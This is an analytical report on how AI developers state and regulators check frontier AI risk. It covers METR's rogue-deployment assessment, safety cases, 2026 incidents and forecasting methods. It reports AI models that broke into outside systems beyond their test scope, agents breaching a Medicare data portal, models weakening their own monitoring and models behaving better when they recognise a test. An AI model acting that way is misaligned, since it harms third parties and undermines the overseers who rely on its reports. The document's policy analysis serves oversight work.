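METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to stop.

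The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR made other concessions to secure their participation. A company could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, until it had approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

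Grossman and Milgrom described how a reader treats missing information as bad news, but this inference is weaker when developers can leave the pilot without anyone being told. A reader who does not know which companies started the pilot cannot hold a withdrawal against any of them. If six developers had joined, with true risks that varied by a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the two riskiest had left, the typical risk among the remaining four would be about a third of that among all six. Nobody outside the process can tell whether anything like this happened.

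Avoiding comparisons has a clearer benefit. A company that cannot gain customers by looking safer than its rivals has less reason to slant what it tells METR, and probably less reason to decline to take part. However, the public learns about the group and very little about each company. This prevents a careful company from using the report to earn the trust premium that Williams and colleagues described, and lets careless companies benefit from the reputation of the others.

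METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions but says future assessments should follow clearer standards for what companies disclose.

METR's reviews of individual companies have had similar constraints. Anthropic could veto publication of the May review. It had the same right over the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether that affected the findings. When a developer holds a veto, readers should allow for the possibility that harsher reviews exist, even if the developer has never used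 it.

### Should developers have to argue that they are safe?

Some of the faults in these documents may come from the task, because an author who has to show that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should for this reason publish risk reports, which would collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and risks that nobody can yet rule out.

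Greenblatt expects that a company unable to write a good safety case would very probably carry on anyway. Its researchers would then face pressure to write a document that made the company look as good as possible, and regularly arguing for safety would distort their thinking. Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce serious safety cases for the most worrying risks, so the underlying evidence will matter more than the argument built on it.

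The main objection is that developers should bear the burden of proof. Whoever bears that burden loses when evidence is scarce. If Harrow never tests Finch on the fifth laboratory stage, a regulator that requires a safety case can refuse approval because of that gap. In a risk report, the same gap might appear as one uncertainty among many, and Harrow could go ahead because nobody had shown that Finch was dangerous.

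Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but does not expect anyone to stop them just because a safety case fails. A focus on safety cases might then produce bad arguments and discourage employees from looking for evidence of danger. Greenblatt would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where critics could challenge it, and wants developers to announce when they can no longer make a convincing one. Ideally, an independent team with the same access as employees would write the report.

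Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision already taken. A proper safety case starts early in development and gathers evidence about hazards throughout, so it should contain much of what Greenblatt wants. After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues note that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected the change.

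Anthropic's documents suggest that whether a document is called a risk report or a safety case matters less than either side implies. Its August report is titled a risk report, but the section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) has the structure of a safety case, resting on eight main claims that are all reassuring. The section also lists ways the assessment could be wrong and includes a review of the assessment by Claude itself.

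The dispute depends on whether anyone can block a release. The burden of proof gives a regulator with that power a reason to use it when the evidence is weak. In most of the world today, nobody has that power, so a failed safety case changes little, and honest evidence may be the most the public can get.

### Stated risk and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, outsiders had a rare chance to compare companies' assurances with what their models did. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than before. It reported that a model had shown a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

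On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

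A separate case came to light days later, from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The models in all of these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release, so the results do not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

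Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that the company had described both tendencies in earlier publications. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the warning signs, but it underestimated where they could lead. In August it cited the incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

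None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not prove that "very low" was the wrong estimate of catastrophic risk. Such labels are also hard to test. If "very low" had meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" 1 in 1,000, the change would have been a tenfold correction, but readers cannot tell from the labels alone how large it was.

The incidents also show that a record without known problems proves little. In March, METR drew some confidence from Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a real system during a test in January. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but neither organisation could have considered the January incident in its assessment.

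Anthropic missed the incident at first because its original search, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts, left out a set from tests that also had internet access. The company found that set while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside review helped expose the incident before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

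OpenAI has had more published cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Anyone who relied on the public record in July to judge OpenAI's containment would have been too optimistic.

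These totals can't be used to rank the companies, because they depend on how hard each company searched and how much it published. Suppose Harrow had ten incidents and found and published eight, while a rival had twenty but found and published only four. Harrow would appear twice as dangerous even though it had half as many incidents. A buyer that ranked developers by disclosed incidents would reward them for searching less carefully.

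### When developers announce danger

Developers have volunteered that their models are dangerous, which they would not do if competition rewarded only low stated risk. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. OpenAI gave its Astra model a "Critical" rating, and eWeek reported in August that the company's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

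Such announcements can also be good advertising, because a model that can break into well-defended software is valuable to anyone who wants to find and fix weaknesses first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The warning therefore had a factual basis, and Anthropic presumably lost some sales by holding back the model. The loss was limited because in June the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

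A developer can describe the risk a model would pose without safeguards or the risk that remains with them. Suppose Harrow says that Finch would add a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 if anyone could use it freely, but only 1 in 100,000 with Harrow's safeguards. The higher figure makes Finch look powerful, and the difference makes the safeguards appear to cut the risk a hundredfold. Harrow could gain by exaggerating the first figure and understating the second. The announcements about Mythos Preview and Astra mainly concerned what the models could do, so they are weak evidence that developers don't understate the remaining risk.

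Admissions of a company's own failures are better evidence, because they don't promote the company. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, disclosed the January incident it had missed and, according to The Next Web's headline, revealed that 133 million chats with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters. It could hardly have hidden some of this, because the British institute published its own account and the organisations whose systems the models had entered needed to know. But it seems that nobody outside the company could have discovered the January incident.

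Axios also reported that Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Caution could explain this, but Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might be too specialised in internal work to release, and that relatively low adoption of the already released Claude Fable 5 might have made another release less attractive. Withholding a model is a costly sign of caution only if the company would otherwise have profited from selling it.

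### Does candour cost a developer anything?

Disclosing risks can bring bad publicity. In February, Anthropic reported that two of its models had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings, including giving small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. It still judged the overall risk to be low. Axios covered the report under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A rival that had never run those tests, or had kept the results private, would not have prompted that headline.

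*State of AI* (Benaich, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official publicly criticised Anthropic in late February for restricting how customers could use its models. This is the best-known dispute over an AI company's government work, but it is weak evidence on whether a frank risk report loses a company contracts, because the official objected to the restrictions, not to a risk report. It does show that a government buyer may not want the most cautious supplier.

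Openness may earn a company more credit with specialist readers than in headlines. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, liked parts of the August report's coverage but thought that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should use its power to request an outside review. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate. Such readers can tell a frank report from a reassuring one, but they are a small part of the market, and most customers will see only the headline.

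### One company supplied most of the record

Outsiders can review a document only if the company publishes or shares it. Anthropic did so repeatedly, which is why most of the mistakes on record are in its documents. If the companies that accept review are also the more careful ones, unreviewed documents are probably worse. They could also be better, since a company with little to hide might see no reason to spend staff time on a review.

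Most of the errors METR found made risk look lower, as one would expect if developers lean towards optimism. But reviewers look hardest for overconfidence, so they are more likely to notice these errors. And because METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions, its reviews are better evidence that the stated risks were weakly supported than that they were too low.

A test of selection would also need contests with winners and losers, and risks stated on a common scale. Even with both, evidence would build up slowly. Among four developers, the most optimistic would win a quarter of the time by chance. It would have to win three contests in a row, which has a 1 in 64 probability by chance, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Someone would also have to estimate the true risks to know which developer had been the most optimistic.

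## Can independent baselines remove the advantage of optimism?

Nobody can measure the true risk of an AI system before its release, but a regulator can check how similar past claims turned out. Planners of roads and railways do this with reference class forecasting. The method is based on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project focus on its details and pay too little attention to how comparable projects ended. They recommended taking an "outside view", which starts from the record of those projects.

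### From past cases to a forecast

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) describes a method in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. The forecaster assumes the new project will do no better or worse than the past ones unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. Adjusting the forecast on weaker evidence would reintroduce the original optimism.

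Eighteen completed road projects in Hong Kong had usable early cost estimates. Final costs ranged from 52% below the estimate to 68% above it. If planners had added 13% to every estimate, about half the projects would have stayed within budget. Adding 44% would have kept about four-fifths within budget. A government with many projects can accept the lower figure, because savings on some roads pay for overruns on others. The higher figure makes more sense for a single project that must not run out of money.

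To test these percentages, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors left out one project at a time, recalculated both uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether each would have covered the omitted project's costs. The lower uplift was enough for nine of the 18 projects and the higher one for 14, close to the intended shares. But all the road projects came from one government department, so the test does not show that the same percentages would work elsewhere.

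A regulator of AI would need past risk claims instead of cost estimates, and records of what happened afterwards instead of final costs. It would probably want a better than even chance that its correction to a claim was large enough, because savings on one system cannot make up for a catastrophe caused by another.

### Britain's compulsory uplifts

The British government made such corrections compulsory for large public projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives percentages to add to capital costs when a department has no better data of its own:

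| Project type | Starting uplift | Lowest uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and software development | 200% | 10% |

The starting uplift is the average by which past projects of that type exceeded their outline estimates. A building or civil engineering project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or difficult to build, so a promoter who calls a project unprecedented receives a larger uplift. Under the same principle, an AI developer who objected that its model was too new for comparison would face a more cautious baseline.

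Planners may reduce the uplift as they address the causes of past overruns, but only once someone independent has verified the evidence. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives the example of a non-standard engineering project estimated at £100 million. A 66% uplift raises this to £166 million. The planners then find a risk that would add £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. They raise the basic cost to £110 million and cut the uplift from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

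This rewards planners for finding and removing dangers, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate the dangers they have removed. If the £30 million risk was really worth £5 million, the project has gained £25 million of unearned credit. Harrow could do the same by overstating how dangerous Finch would be without its safeguards.

The current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), still requires the adjustment. It tells public bodies to measure their own past forecast errors and to use the general percentages only if they lack that evidence. They should normally keep the added amount out of the project's budget, because the government insures itself, and use it to estimate the reserve they may need.

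### Did the uplifts work?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared British projects from before and after the change. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Under the new rules, 62% of projects finished within budget, against a target of 50%. In the United States, where planners used computer simulations without reference classes, 53% finished within budget, against a target of 70%.

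The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the improvement. The earlier figure came from a government review of 50 large projects of many kinds, and the later one from 39 transport projects, 35 of them roads. The Treasury's historical record also started from outline estimates, while Park started from the final approval, after much of the usual increase has happened. In Sweden, Eliasson found that costs rose by only about 7% after that point. Park also left out cancelled and unfinished projects, which would have included some of the worst.

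Part of the improvement is also arithmetic. If a road estimated at £100 million costs £138 million, a budget of £138 million removes the 38% overrun, even if nobody understands roads any better. A correct total is still useful, because a government may decide not to build the road at that price. But the new budgets did not show which projects would go over budget. The typical British project finished about 5% under budget, while the worst went 176% over.

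Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method could correct deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg argued in 2006 that the method had little potential where political or financial motives were the main cause. Kahneman told Park that it could correct both mistakes and lies, as long as independent agencies carried out the check. Park considers the British results consistent with Kahneman's view, although the study could not separate mistakes from lies in any particular project.

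*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, covers 61 articles and finds the evidence for the method mostly favourable but unsettled. In most comparisons, its forecasts were more accurate than conventional estimates. But a long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement, because the people applying the method had interests of their own. Another study applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some bad dams but also rejected some good ones, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better.

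Cantarelli and colleagues also warn that sponsors who expect an uplift can lower their first estimate to cancel it out. If a regulator multiplies every stated risk by four, Harrow can divide its figure by four before submitting it. The understatement would eventually enter the record and raise the uplift, but Harrow could then divide by a larger number. This is possible because the uplift is applied to the applicant's own figure. Applicants have much less control over a baseline that someone else calculates from other cases.

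### The same uplift leaves the same winner

If a regulator multiplies every stated risk by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, so the developer with the lowest figure would still win a contest. But the multiplication can change who passes a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and three developers state risks of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000, so all three pass. If the regulator multiplies each figure by four, the highest becomes 1 in 5,000 and that developer fails, while the other two still pass.

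The developer that fails may have been the only candid applicant of the three. A uniform uplift therefore makes the regulator stricter but doesn't help it distinguish careful developers from optimistic ones. The regulator can do that only by treating claims differently according to the evidence behind them.

### Giving weak evidence less weight

Statisticians have a standard way to do this, called shrinkage, which pulls each stated figure towards a baseline and pulls harder when the evidence is weak. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of adjustment as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. The formula is:

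adjusted value = baseline + w × (stated value − baseline)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance measures how much the true risks of comparable systems differ from one another. The error variance measures how far a developer's estimate is likely to be from the truth. Both are squared standard deviations. As the developer's estimate improves from little better than a guess to very precise, w rises from near 0 to near 1, and the regulator's estimate moves from near the baseline to near the developer's stated figure.

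Risks are easiest to work with as powers of ten, so 1 in 100 becomes −2 and 1 in 10,000 becomes −4. Suppose the record of comparable systems gives a baseline of −2, with a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of ten). Developer A states −4 on thin evidence, with a typical error of 1.5 (a factor of about 32). Developer B states −3.5 (about 1 in 3,200) after much better tests, with a typical error of 0.5 (a factor of about three).

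For A, w is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 0.31, and for B it is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The adjusted values are:

- A: −2 + 0.31 × (−4 + 2) = −2.6, or about 1 in 410
- B: −2 + 0.8 × (−3.5 + 2) = −3.2, or about 1 in 1,600

A stated a risk three times lower than B's, but B now ranks as nearly four times safer. The regulator has not accused A of lying, and A's system may be as safe as A says. If better tests confirmed A's figure of 1 in 10,000 with an error as small as B's, A's adjusted risk would fall to 1 in 4,000 and A would regain the lead. Ranking by adjusted risk therefore gives developers with low stated risks a reason to gather good evidence, whereas ranking by stated risk tends to favour the noisiest estimates.

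Shrinkage also makes it harder to gain by stating a lower number. Because A's evidence is weak, dividing its stated risk by ten only halves its adjusted risk. A would have to claim a risk of about 1 in 790,000 to match B's adjusted risk.

If the baseline and both variances are correct and developers report honestly, the adjusted figures are right on average even for the system that the regulator picks, so the winner's curse disappears. The order changes only if the quality of the evidence differs, so three developers with equally good tests would stay in the same order, although the winner's figure would be less misleading. The output floor for banks also limits the gain from a low figure, but it does so regardless of how good the evidence is.

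The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed. If huge errors are fairly common, the regulator should discount extreme claims more heavily than the formula does, because a stated risk of one in a billion would then be more likely to come from a mistake than from an exceptionally safe system.

### Overstating precision

Developer A can win more easily by overstating its accuracy than by claiming a risk of 1 in 790,000. It can keep its stated risk at 1 in 10,000 and claim a typical error of a factor of three instead of 32. This raises its w from 0.31 to 0.8 and lowers its adjusted risk from 1 in 410 to 1 in 4,000, well below B's. Even claiming a factor of six would put A ahead of B. A regulator would find this exaggeration hard to catch, because one result seldom shows whether an estimate was as accurate as claimed.

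A developer with bad results has the opposite incentive. If honest tests suggest a risk of 1 in 10, worse than the baseline, precise evidence gives an adjusted risk of about 1 in 16, while vague evidence gives about 1 in 49. This developer would benefit from running a small trial and stressing how uncertain its results are.

The regulator therefore has to set the error itself. It could assign a typical error to each kind of evidence based on how far that kind has been wrong before, whether it is a staff survey, a trial with forty novices or an attack by independent testers. It could also set a minimum standard of testing and refuse to assess anything weaker. Both approaches require past cases, which are scarce for rare disasters.

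### Rockets or airliners?

The Space Shuttle shows what a baseline can add when a disaster is rare. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

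Earlier rocket flights provided a reference class for the Shuttle. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 of them, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle must be far more reliable. They were adjusting for the reliability the Shuttle needed, without strong evidence that it had achieved it.

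When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA also told the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. On the engineers' estimate, it would have been 39%. If an outside assessor had started from the 1 in 50 record of earlier rockets and given the managers' claim the same weight as developer A's, the adjusted risk would have been about 1 in 520. That is too low by a factor of almost eight, compared with about 1,500 for the managers' estimate. The record of earlier rockets alone would have been closer to the actual loss rate than the adjusted figure.

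The main objection to such a baseline is that designs improve. NASA changed the Shuttle after Challenger, and in 1996 its managers said that the changes had made it safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used thirty years of flights to recalculate the risk from the first mission onwards and show how reliability had grown. NASA's analysts put the risk on the early flights at about 1 in 10. The Shuttle lost one vehicle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 110, which fits this account. But two losses are too few to prove it, because even if the risk had been constant, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one of them falling in the first 25 flights.

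NASA's managers also seem to have overestimated the improvement. *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005) reported that the new estimate was more than twice the estimate before Columbia was lost in 2003. NASA had therefore put the risk below 1 in 200 when it had already lost one Shuttle in 112 flights. A regulator can allow for improvement, but it should ask for the kind of independent proof that the Treasury requires before an uplift is reduced.

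Early flights seem to have been much riskier than the baseline for mature rockets. Engineers have had less time to find the faults in a new design, so a baseline that mixes first flights with later ones can understate the risk of a first flight.

### Melted cores and missing causes

Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimating the chance of each, and adding up those chances. The total for a single plant is commonly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year.

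The baseline rate of nuclear reactor accidents more than doubles depending on what the assessor counts. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, give an observed rate of about 1 in 4,800 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents raises the rate to 1 in 2,900. Adding three lesser accidents in which some fuel melted, at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, raises it to about 1 in 1,800.

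If the world average were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 2,000, so that average is hard to reconcile with this record. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been 18%, so the record is only weak evidence against that average. The observed rate is also not a fair estimate for every plant, because Chernobyl had a Soviet design that Western countries did not use, and many operators improved their plants after each accident. A few poor plants can raise the average for a fleet that is mostly much safer.

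Engineers' calculations can include only the failures they have thought of. Some assessments covered faults inside the plant but left out floods or earthquakes, or treated them separately. An observed rate includes accidents from every cause, foreseen or not. Harrow's argument about five laboratory stages has the same weakness as the calculations, because an attacker might find a route that skips one of the stages.

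### What could a frontier AI model be compared with?

Earlier AI models are the obvious reference class, but none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that safety cases are mainly about. Suppose forty comparable models had each been in use for a year without one. Even if each model had a 1 in 14 chance of causing a catastrophe that year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The record could rule out very high risks, but it could hardly test Harrow's claim of a 1 in 100,000 risk.

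Growing capability makes a clean record even less informative. In spaceflight and nuclear power, later designs tend to be safer, so the record of older designs may overstate their risk. A new AI model can usually do more than its predecessors, including more harm, so the record of older models may understate its risk. If a chatbot could not plan an attack, its record of never helping anyone carry one out is weak evidence about a successor that can plan one. A regulator could limit the reference class to models of similar ability, but the most capable model would then have no reference class.

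Reviewers of other new technologies have had this problem. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of fusion power plants, which nobody had yet built commercially. The study recommended using non-fusion projects of similar novelty and complexity as a reference class. For AI, that class might be the first years of new rockets, reactors or medicines. It would correct the belief that a new technology will work as planned, but it would not supply a credible yearly probability of a biological attack.

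Disclosed incidents are more numerous, and a regulator could count them per million hours of use. They include cases of models entering outside computer systems or weakening their own monitoring. But the count depends on how hard each company looks for incidents and how many it discloses. Suppose five developers each have 20 incidents, and one of them hides 16. If the regulator sets each developer's baseline from its own record, the one hiding incidents cuts its baseline by 80%. If the regulator pools the records, the total falls from 100 to 84, and everyone's baseline falls by 16%.

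Pooling therefore weakens the reason to hide incidents, but it also lets a careless developer share the record of careful ones. The regulator would still need compulsory reporting and its own searches of a random sample of logs, like the repeat measurements at factories in Gujarat. It would also need to know how much each model was used, since twenty incidents in a thousand hours is a far higher rate than twenty in a billion.

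The past gap between what developers stated and what others observed looks more promising. It most closely matches the cost overruns for which planners built the method, and measuring it does not require a catastrophe. Suppose Harrow states that attackers will get past Finch's safeguards in 1 attempt in 1,000, and independent testers later succeed in 1 in 200, five times as often. A regulator could collect such ratios from many developers and look at their spread. If the median of thirty ratios were three, and four-fifths were below twenty, the regulator would adjust the next claim of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 330 for an even chance that the observed rate will be no higher, or to 1 in 50 for an 80% chance.

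The European Code of Practice already requires developers to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they set a safety margin. To build a record of that accuracy, developers would have to state more of their claims as numbers before anyone knows the results. A change of rating from "very low" to "low" cannot enter the calculation unless the developer defines those terms. The regulator would also need results for models that failed or never went on sale. Risk estimates low enough to meet a limit tend to be too low even when every developer is honest, so a record of approved models alone would overstate the typical error among all applicants.

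Gaps for frequent events may not apply to rare ones. A developer could be good at predicting how often users get round a filter but very bad at predicting whether anyone would use the answer to build a weapon. The gaps could also grow as models change, for example if newer models recognise tests more often and behave better during them. Recent cases should therefore count for more than old ones, although this leaves fewer cases to work with.

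### Who picks the class?

A small change in the reference class can change the baseline a lot. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives a median cost overrun of 20% for 117 bridge and tunnel projects worldwide, but 51% for British projects, of which there were only six. A planner with a £100 million bridge could therefore defend a budget of £120 million or £151 million, depending on whether foreign projects count. The report treats fewer than 20 cases as too few and recommends the worldwide figure.

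A narrow reference class contains cases more like the new one but too few to show the spread of outcomes, while a broad class has plenty of cases, many of them irrelevant. Since neither choice is plainly wrong, an applicant can pick whichever makes its system look safer and give a respectable reason. NASA's managers did this when they compared the Shuttle with an airliner.

A powerful applicant may also avoid the standard class. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, used its own detailed risk assessments instead of the percentage uplifts. These assessments drew on the final costs of earlier projects, so HS2 did not ignore the outside view. But its costs later rose so much that the government cancelled the line from Birmingham to Manchester in 2023. A standard uplift might not have been large enough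 either. The largest AI developers could make a similar case for special treatment, since they have the most data and staff to analyse it.

Cantarelli and colleagues recommend separating the people who make the original estimate from those who adjust it, and setting clear rules for which cases belong in the reference class. An AI regulator could publish its class before any developer submits a figure, which would stop both sides from choosing it to suit a particular applicant. But a body independent of the developer could still choose unfairly. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies might prefer a lenient class, and an agency that fears blame for an accident might prefer a harsh one.

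The choice of reference class matters most for the developer with the weakest evidence, because its adjusted figure depends mostly on the baseline. In the earlier example, B beats A when the baseline is 1 in 100. If the regulator chose a class with a baseline safer than about 1 in 1,500, A would win again with the same stated risk and thin evidence. The regulator can repeat the calculation with each class that a reasonable critic might propose. If the winner changes, the regulator does not yet know which system is safer and should ask A for better tests before choosing.

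## Which other rules change the payoff to optimism?

A baseline corrects a low risk estimate after a developer submits it, while other rules change what the developer can gain by submitting one. A regulator can check the estimate, take the choice of assessor away from the developer, penalize errors later, or stop rewarding the lowest estimate. Most of these rules are better at deterring deliberate understatement than at correcting honest error.

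### Checking the strongest claim

Thoroughly checking a safety case is expensive, so a regulator with several applicants will want to make as few checks as it can. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) worked out the best way to do this in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. In their model, someone has one prize to give, and every applicant wants it. Each applicant privately knows how much the giver would benefit from choosing them, and the giver can pay to learn the truth about any applicant.

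Under the best rule, the giver names a favoured applicant in advance and sets a threshold for the claimed benefit minus the cost of checking it. If no other applicant exceeds the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the giver checks the applicant with the highest claim net of checking costs and awards them the prize if the claim is true.

Suppose a regulator has one permit to give to Harrow or one of two rivals. Each system's public benefit, after subtracting expected harm, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. Checking a claim costs $8 million, and Harrow is the favoured applicant. If the better rival claims a benefit of r million dollars, choosing the better of that rival and Harrow, instead of always choosing Harrow, adds r²/200 million dollars on average. That equals the cost of a check when r is 40. So if both rivals claim less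 than $40 million, which happens 16% of the time, Harrow gets the permit unchecked. Otherwise the regulator checks the highest of the three claims.

Under this rule, the average benefit is $67.6 million after subtracting the cost of checks. It would be $67 million if the regulator always checked the highest claim. With no checks it would be $50 million, because every developer would claim the maximum and the regulator could do no better than choose at random.

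Nobody gains by exaggerating. A rival can win only by passing a check, which a false claim would fail. Harrow's own claim has no effect on whether it wins unchecked, and otherwise it too must pass a check to win. The regulator therefore doesn't need a fine, whereas in the earlier example, where it caught only one understatement in twenty, the penalty had to be six times the value of the contract.

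Under this rule, the regulator should favour the applicant that costs most to check, other things being equal, so a developer could gain by making its system hard to inspect. If checking Harrow cost $18 million and checking each rival still cost $8 million, the rivals would have to claim more than $50 million to trigger a check, and Harrow would win unchecked a quarter of the time. The regulator would also have to keep paying for checks that never catch anyone, since applicants tell the truth only because they expect to be checked. A finance ministry looking for savings could easily mistake those checks for waste.

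The model covers shading but not honest error, because it assumes that applicants know their own value and that a check always reveals the truth. If Harrow's staff sincerely believe a figure that is too low, they will pass a check on whether they reported their evidence accurately, and the strongest claim will still tend to be the one most helped by luck.

Threshold approval needs a different rule because any number of applicants may pass. A developer that would fail if it were candid has reason to exaggerate unless the fine for failing a check is large enough. The fine must be at least the value of approval if the regulator checks half the applicants at random, and at least nine times that value if it checks one in ten.

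### Licensed verifiers

Governments that lack the staff for such checks could license private bodies to do them. Supporters of these independent verification organisations argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency would, and that competition would keep their standards up to date.

California has adopted a mild version. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for such organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The SB 813 framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The stricter AB 1405 requires a state registry by 1 January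 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring annual outside audits of major frontier developers.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. McNerney's office lists no such shield in the signed law. Connecticut has a weaker incentive in a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

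AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that refuses to certify its clients may lose them, as New York's garages lost customers when they failed cars. The more a certificate is worth in court, the more a developer gains from a lenient verifier. The same problem would arise under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

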